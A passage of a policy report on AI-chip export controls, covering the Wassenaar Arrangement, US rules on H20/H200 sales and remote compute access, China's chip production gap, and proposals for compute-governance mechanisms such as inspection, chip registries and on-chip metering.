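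This is partly the United States' choice, because it exempts key allies from its extraterritorial rules on equipment. In testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, McGuire (2025) recommended suspending the exemptions until those allies adopt fully matching restrictions. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would give them 240 days to align their restrictions before American rules applied to their companies' sales. *Lithography War*, by the pseudonymous chip-industry writer @lithos_graphein (2026), reported in November 2026 that the bill was now attached to the Senate's defence bill. It also reported that the bill would ban sales of all immersion tools to China, and that the Senate version would cut off servicing of the estimated 350 advanced machines already there.

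Chen and Tozzi report that the Dutch cabinet opposes the bill as an infringement of Dutch sovereignty. China's regulations of April 2026 also allow it to forbid companies operating there from complying with foreign rules it considers unjustified. ASML could then face contradictory orders from Washington and Beijing.

CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* warns that American toolmakers are losing revenue they would have spent on research, because Chinese chipmakers are replacing American tools with domestic ones and with those of third countries. Matching controls would remove the third-country suppliers' advantage but would not stop Chinese toolmakers from replacing American ones. *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints*, from Georgetown University's CSET, reports that American, Dutch and Japanese firms together hold more than 90 percent of the equipment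 market, which gives their governments large potential leverage. But it adds that governments often license sales to China.

### American reversals on AI accelerators

The United States has used its own discretion just as freely. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that the second Trump administration imposed a licence requirement in 2025 on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to stay within American limits for China. In August the administration approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, the MI308, on condition that the government received 15 percent of the proceeds. In July it had dropped a new licence requirement for chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American companies. Some former officials objected that Washington was trading national security decisions for revenue and commercial concessions.

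The administration then agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. This chip has more memory than the H100 and the same computing speed, so a server with eight of them also exceeds the Wassenaar threshold for computers. Members must require a licence to export such a server, but the United States can still approve exports to China.

According to Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, supporters of the sales want to keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software instead of pushing them towards Huawei. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, conclude that in the short term H200 sales help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of computing power for training frontier models.

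In January 2026, China's government told customs agents to block imports of Nvidia's H200 chip. Lutnick said on 22 April that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China because Beijing had not let companies buy them, according to *Where Are They Now*, a newsletter from Eye on China.

Exports of advanced accelerators to China still need an American licence. The US government has been willing to grant licences for the H20, the MI308 and the H200, but its declared policy is to keep Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips out of China. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, complains that policy on advanced chips has become less clear. The November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the existing licence requirements and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for accelerators that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and nobody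 enforced.

### The case for leaving the decision to each state

The best argument for national discretion is that the arrangement would not have been formed without it. Its founders had just closed CoCom, and few of them would have joined a new body that could overrule their export decisions, least of all one that included Russia. Governments still guard this power. *Export Controls*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), notes that EU states treat export controls as national security and often sideline the Commission, even though they have pooled most of their trade policy.

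This explains why members have no veto over one another's exports, but not why they have no duty to consult. The three sister regimes, which cover missiles, nuclear goods and chemical weapons, all expect a member to consult the government that refused a sale before approving a similar one. In 2002, 28 of Wassenaar's 33 members also belonged to all three, so most members had accepted consultation for those goods but would not accept it for chipmaking equipment. They agreed that those weapons were dangerous, but not that China's chip plants were.

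A consultation rule would also have had limits. In January 2001 Russia shipped nuclear fuel to an Indian power station, although 32 of the 34 members of the nuclear regime who attended a special meeting had declared that the shipment would breach Russia's commitments. Such a rule might have delayed Aixtron's sale of chipmaking equipment, but it would not have applied to the immersion DUV machines that China stockpiled in 2023, because the list did not cover them.

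A CoCom-style veto would have been stronger than licensing by each state. It would also have bound the United States, since any other member could have blocked its sales of H200 servers to China.

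## China outside the arrangement, and what this means for governing AI through chips

For AI compute, the most important governments outside the Wassenaar Arrangement are those of China and Taiwan. China increasingly makes its own accelerators, and Taiwan is home to TSMC. Singapore and Malaysia are also outside, and many chips pass through them or end up there because both are trading and data-centre hubs.

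Taiwan and Singapore voluntarily copy the control list into their own law, and Malaysia's strategic trade law of 2010 uses a list that follows the EU's. Their governments can require licences for most of the goods that members control, but they have no say in what goes on the list and don't receive members' confidential notices of refused sales. Taiwan has almost no chance of joining, because most members do not recognise it as a state. Copying the list also does little to control AI accelerators, since a server with eight of Nvidia's B300s falls far below the list's threshold for computers.

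SIPRI reports that since 2020 China too has brought its national control lists closer to those of the arrangement and related regimes, and has made them more detailed.

### Why China never joined

China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and applied in the same decade to join the Wassenaar Arrangement and the regimes for missiles and for chemical and biological weapons. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI explain that these applications stalled because members remained concerned about China's record on proliferation, and that China then lost interest.

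Chinese officials also have historical reasons to distrust such groups, because CoCom restricted exports to China for decades. In a 2026 report for the Dutch research network China Kennisnetwerk, Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Rogier Creemers trace export controls from that anti-Communist origin, through non-proliferation, to their present use in economic warfare.

The UN General Assembly adopted Chinese-sponsored resolutions in 2021, 2022 and 2024 against "undue restrictions" on access to technology for peaceful purposes, especially for developing countries. In 2022 China left open creating alternatives to the existing regimes, but the 2024 resolution asks states only to draw up guiding principles.

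China has built export controls that resemble the American ones it criticises. Its Export Control Law of 2020 and the regulations that followed apply to foreign companies that re-export Chinese goods. Since 2023 it has required licences for a growing range of critical minerals, many of which the multilateral regimes do not control. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In October 2025 it extended its controls on certain materials beyond its borders, then suspended the measure for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi reached an agreement.

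Chipmakers need several of these materials, so China can respond to chip controls by restricting exports of the materials. The threat has already worked, as the 2025 deal over rare earth magnets and chip design software showed. The licensing process also gives Beijing information about foreign buyers. European importers complain that Chinese officials ask how they will use the materials and even request photographs of production lines, and Bromley and Maletta note that China now has a far more detailed picture of which companies depend on it.

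### Smuggled, home-made and rented computing power

Diversion often runs through subsidiaries or intermediaries in a third country. The breach happens after export, so the paperwork may be accurate when the chips leave. *Beyond Chips*, an overview of US policy by the Washington think tank American Action Forum, says smuggling persists mainly because enforcers cannot track chips at scale, but it does not estimate the volume. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who says that diversion is "relatively small and insignificant" according to most assessments. The technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts smuggled Nvidia chips among the main reasons Chinese developers stayed close to the American frontier. Without a register of where chips are, it will be hard to tell who is right. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress,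 would require stronger tracking and make chip companies report suspected misuse.

China's own production is easier to estimate. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the performance of each company's chips by the number it makes. They estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* suggests that the gap is wider, and that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output.

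One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to an accelerator. The research group Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028, and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory, it would produce about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

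Governments have responded to Chinese chip production mainly by controlling chipmaking equipment. The United States has also made it harder for Chinese designers to have their chips made elsewhere. Foreign factories must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and in November 2026 the United States gave them fewer ways to do so when the designer is from a country that needs a licence.

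A Chinese company can use accelerators without shipping them to China by renting time on them in, for example, a Malaysian data centre and sending its work there over the internet. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report from ServerNews citing the South China Morning Post, puts this remote capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Analysts calculate such equivalents by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. The 2027 forecast is probably too high, because it appeared three weeks before the United States restricted such rentals.

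### The American rule of November 2026

The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to export advanced AI chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of computing to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A company counts if its headquarters or parent company is in one of those places.

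The threshold is 12 million TPP, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s or 220 B300s, using the TPP scores given earlier. Data centres that operate as a linked whole count as one.

The licence requirement also applies when a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips have arrived. Operators that were already doing so must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions. Officials will decide case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

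To address diversion, a separate provision now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company or its subsidiary and the exporter reports the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the American export control system.

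A customer could still rent smaller amounts of compute from several unconnected operators. Ansari compares this to splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit, and notes that it is hard to detect unless the operators share information. The rule makes each operator investigate who owns its customers, but this would not reveal what those customers rent elsewhere.

The United States could act alone because its law applies to American technology abroad. It had little reason to work through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members control exports of listed items rather than the use of a machine after delivery. Russia could have vetoed a proposal, and none of the five countries is a member. The United States had also pulled back from the arrangement's work. Bromley and Maletta cite reports that in March 2025 the Commerce Department restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply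 reduced staff contacts with foreign governments.

The process was unusual even within the US government. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026) reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." By acting alone, the United States avoided years of negotiation, but the rule now depends partly on cooperation from governments that had no vote on it, such as Singapore's and Malaysia's.

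### How far behind China is, and why

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that it has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the campus's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and projects that it will reach 141,000 in early 2028. The Chinese capacity abroad reported by ServerNews is about 12 times Horinger's present capacity.

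Epoch AI's researchers used satellite images to see which buildings were finished and whether their cooling fans were turning. They then estimated capacity from the cooling equipment, company disclosures and the efficiency of the chips available to Huawei. The gap would still be very large even if the estimate were wrong by a fair margin. But the estimate compares single sites, so it would understate China's position if Chinese companies spread their chips over more sites.

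Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia to US export controls, and a shortage of electricity is an unlikely explanation because China has abundant energy. Credit for this lag belongs mainly to the United States and to the Dutch and Japanese governments, which joined it in restricting chipmaking equipment. The Wassenaar Arrangement's clearest contribution was its control list entry on EUV machines.

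Critics reply that the controls encourage China to become self-sufficient sooner. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular AI models and are beginning to train them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the Chinese company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Epoch AI expects growing Chinese production to narrow the gap in high-bandwidth memory several-fold by 2028.

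The mechanism is plausible. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. Developers who can't get them can train on Chinese chips at a higher cost, which gives Chinese chipmakers customers they would otherwise struggle to win. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls speed up a rival's innovation while lax ones allow evasion to continue, though the model isn't evidence that this has happened.

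China wanted its own chip industry long before these controls, and it has since turned away H200s that Washington was willing to let it buy, so lifting the controls would not necessarily have ended its drive for self-reliance, though the controls may have strengthened it. *Technology as Leverage* (Swedish Institute of International Affairs, 2026) notes that China's new five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in critical technologies. But so far, China appears to have lost much more computing power to the controls than it has gained from any extra production they prompted. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting 3 million H200s to China in 2026 would have given it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

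### Holding back a rival or limiting everyone

A few suppliers can try to keep compute from a rival, because American, Dutch and Japanese firms dominate chipmaking equipment. Limiting dangerous AI development everywhere is a different aim, and a country far behind in compute can still have enough to do harm.

Horinger illustrates the difference. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI puts the campus's peak speed at 1.6 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second. If all of it worked on one model at a third of that speed, it would reach the EU threshold in this time:

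10²⁵ ÷ (1.6 × 10²⁰ × ⅓) ≈ 190,000 seconds, or just over two days

A training run a hundred times larger would take about seven months. Developers also need less compute each year to reach a given level of performance. Export controls can therefore delay a dangerous Chinese model or make it more expensive, but a dependable limit would need China's agreement.

Any body that works like the Wassenaar Arrangement therefore faces a dilemma over China. Admitting China under the consensus rule would give it the veto that Russia already uses, but if China stays outside, nothing the body agrees will restrain Chinese production. Bromley and Maletta suggest that members review China's pending application, in the hope that closer involvement would encourage China to bring its controls back towards the agreed lists, though they accept that this would be very difficult at present. Admitting China would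 also make a new Wassenaar control on AI accelerators even less likely, since China would be voting on a restriction that its rivals want to use against it.

China's membership of the nuclear regime is a more hopeful precedent. SIPRI reports that China actively helps revise that regime's control lists. A Chinese veto is less of a threat there because all the members, including China, want to stop more states or terrorists from acquiring nuclear weapons.

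In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) look for a similar common interest in AI. They propose that states treat advanced chips like enriched uranium and keep them from terrorists and small pariah states, and they think China might do so for its own safety. They note that the United States cooperated with both the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. But keeping chips from these groups would not restrain the United States' or China's own AI projects. They rely instead on each country's fear that the other would sabotage a project it found threatening.

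### Adding inspection

Wasil and colleagues see the arrangement mainly as a warning about consensus, which can produce gridlock and prevent an agreement from keeping up with technology. They also consider inspection essential to any AI agreement, and the arrangement has none. They suggest that a broad agreement could give leading AI nations permanent seats or extra voting power.

The chemical weapons body, another of their cases, uses a different voting rule. A member that suspects another of cheating can request an inspection at short notice, and the suspect cannot refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the executive council can stop the inspection. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's consensus rule, the suspect could block it alone.

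Inspection has limits as well. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, before international inspectors found it. Inspectors also could not make Syria comply with the ban on chemical weapons, partly because Russia protected Syria with vetoes in the UN Security Council. Even if no country could veto inspections under an AI agreement, a country could still veto penalties.

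*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that builds on the arrangement's design. States would agree on a list of controlled AI chips and license exports nationally, as Wassenaar members do now. An international council would also limit how many chips each type of buyer could have. Inspectors would visit major buyers and check the chips on site against a global registry, using an identifier built into each chip. The rules would be binding, because the authors think states would have too much to gain from breaking voluntary ones.

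They acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist. China's place in it is also unclear. They name the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as examples of governments that might set production quotas. If only those governments took part, Huawei's output would remain uncapped.

Other proposals would build the checks into the chips. In one on-chip metering design, small security circuits hold an allowance that falls with each authorised calculation, so the chip needs a new licence when the allowance runs out. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that chips estimate their location from signal delays and shut down if moved to a forbidden country. Location checks would help against diversion but not against remote access, because a rented chip stays in a permitted country.

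Ansari assesses 20 such mechanisms and finds that those most useful for verifying a treaty are the least developed. The table gives some examples.

| Readiness | Mechanism | What it could tell or do |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Physical inspection | Confirm which machines are at a declared site |
| Usable now | Monitoring of electricity use | Reveal a large data centre, but not reliably what it is doing |
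| Near-term | Chip registry | Record who should have each chip |
| Needs research | On-chip metering | Count the calculations a chip performs |
| Needs research | Proof of training | Check a developer's account of a training run without exposing its secrets |
| Needs research | Hardware off-switch | Stop a chip that lacks authorisation |

Ansari cites estimates that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that enough of the new chips would come into use after another four years. Even if development started immediately, enough chips would not be in use until the early 2030s. By then chip production may be less concentrated, and developers may be able to spread training over many small sites. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, though it is unclear whether this can work for frontier models.

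Governments that import chips also object that a remote off-switch would give the countries that make the chips, above all the United States, power over other countries' infrastructure. One answer is to require approval from several governments before certain training runs, but nobody has yet put a detailed design into practice.

A state could also tamper with the chips. Ansari thinks even a powerful government would find it impractical to alter thousands of them one by one, and argues that the chips don't have to prevent tampering as long as it leaves evidence that inspectors can find. A hidden flaw added during design or manufacturing is a greater danger, because every chip would carry it. China could add such a flaw to any chip that Huawei designs and a Chinese factory makes.

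Keeping Nvidia's chips out of China through export controls conflicts with the aim of governing AI through safeguards on chips, because it leaves Chinese developers more dependent on chips whose safeguards only China could install. Physical inspection is possible now, whoever made the hardware, but China would have to let the inspectors in.
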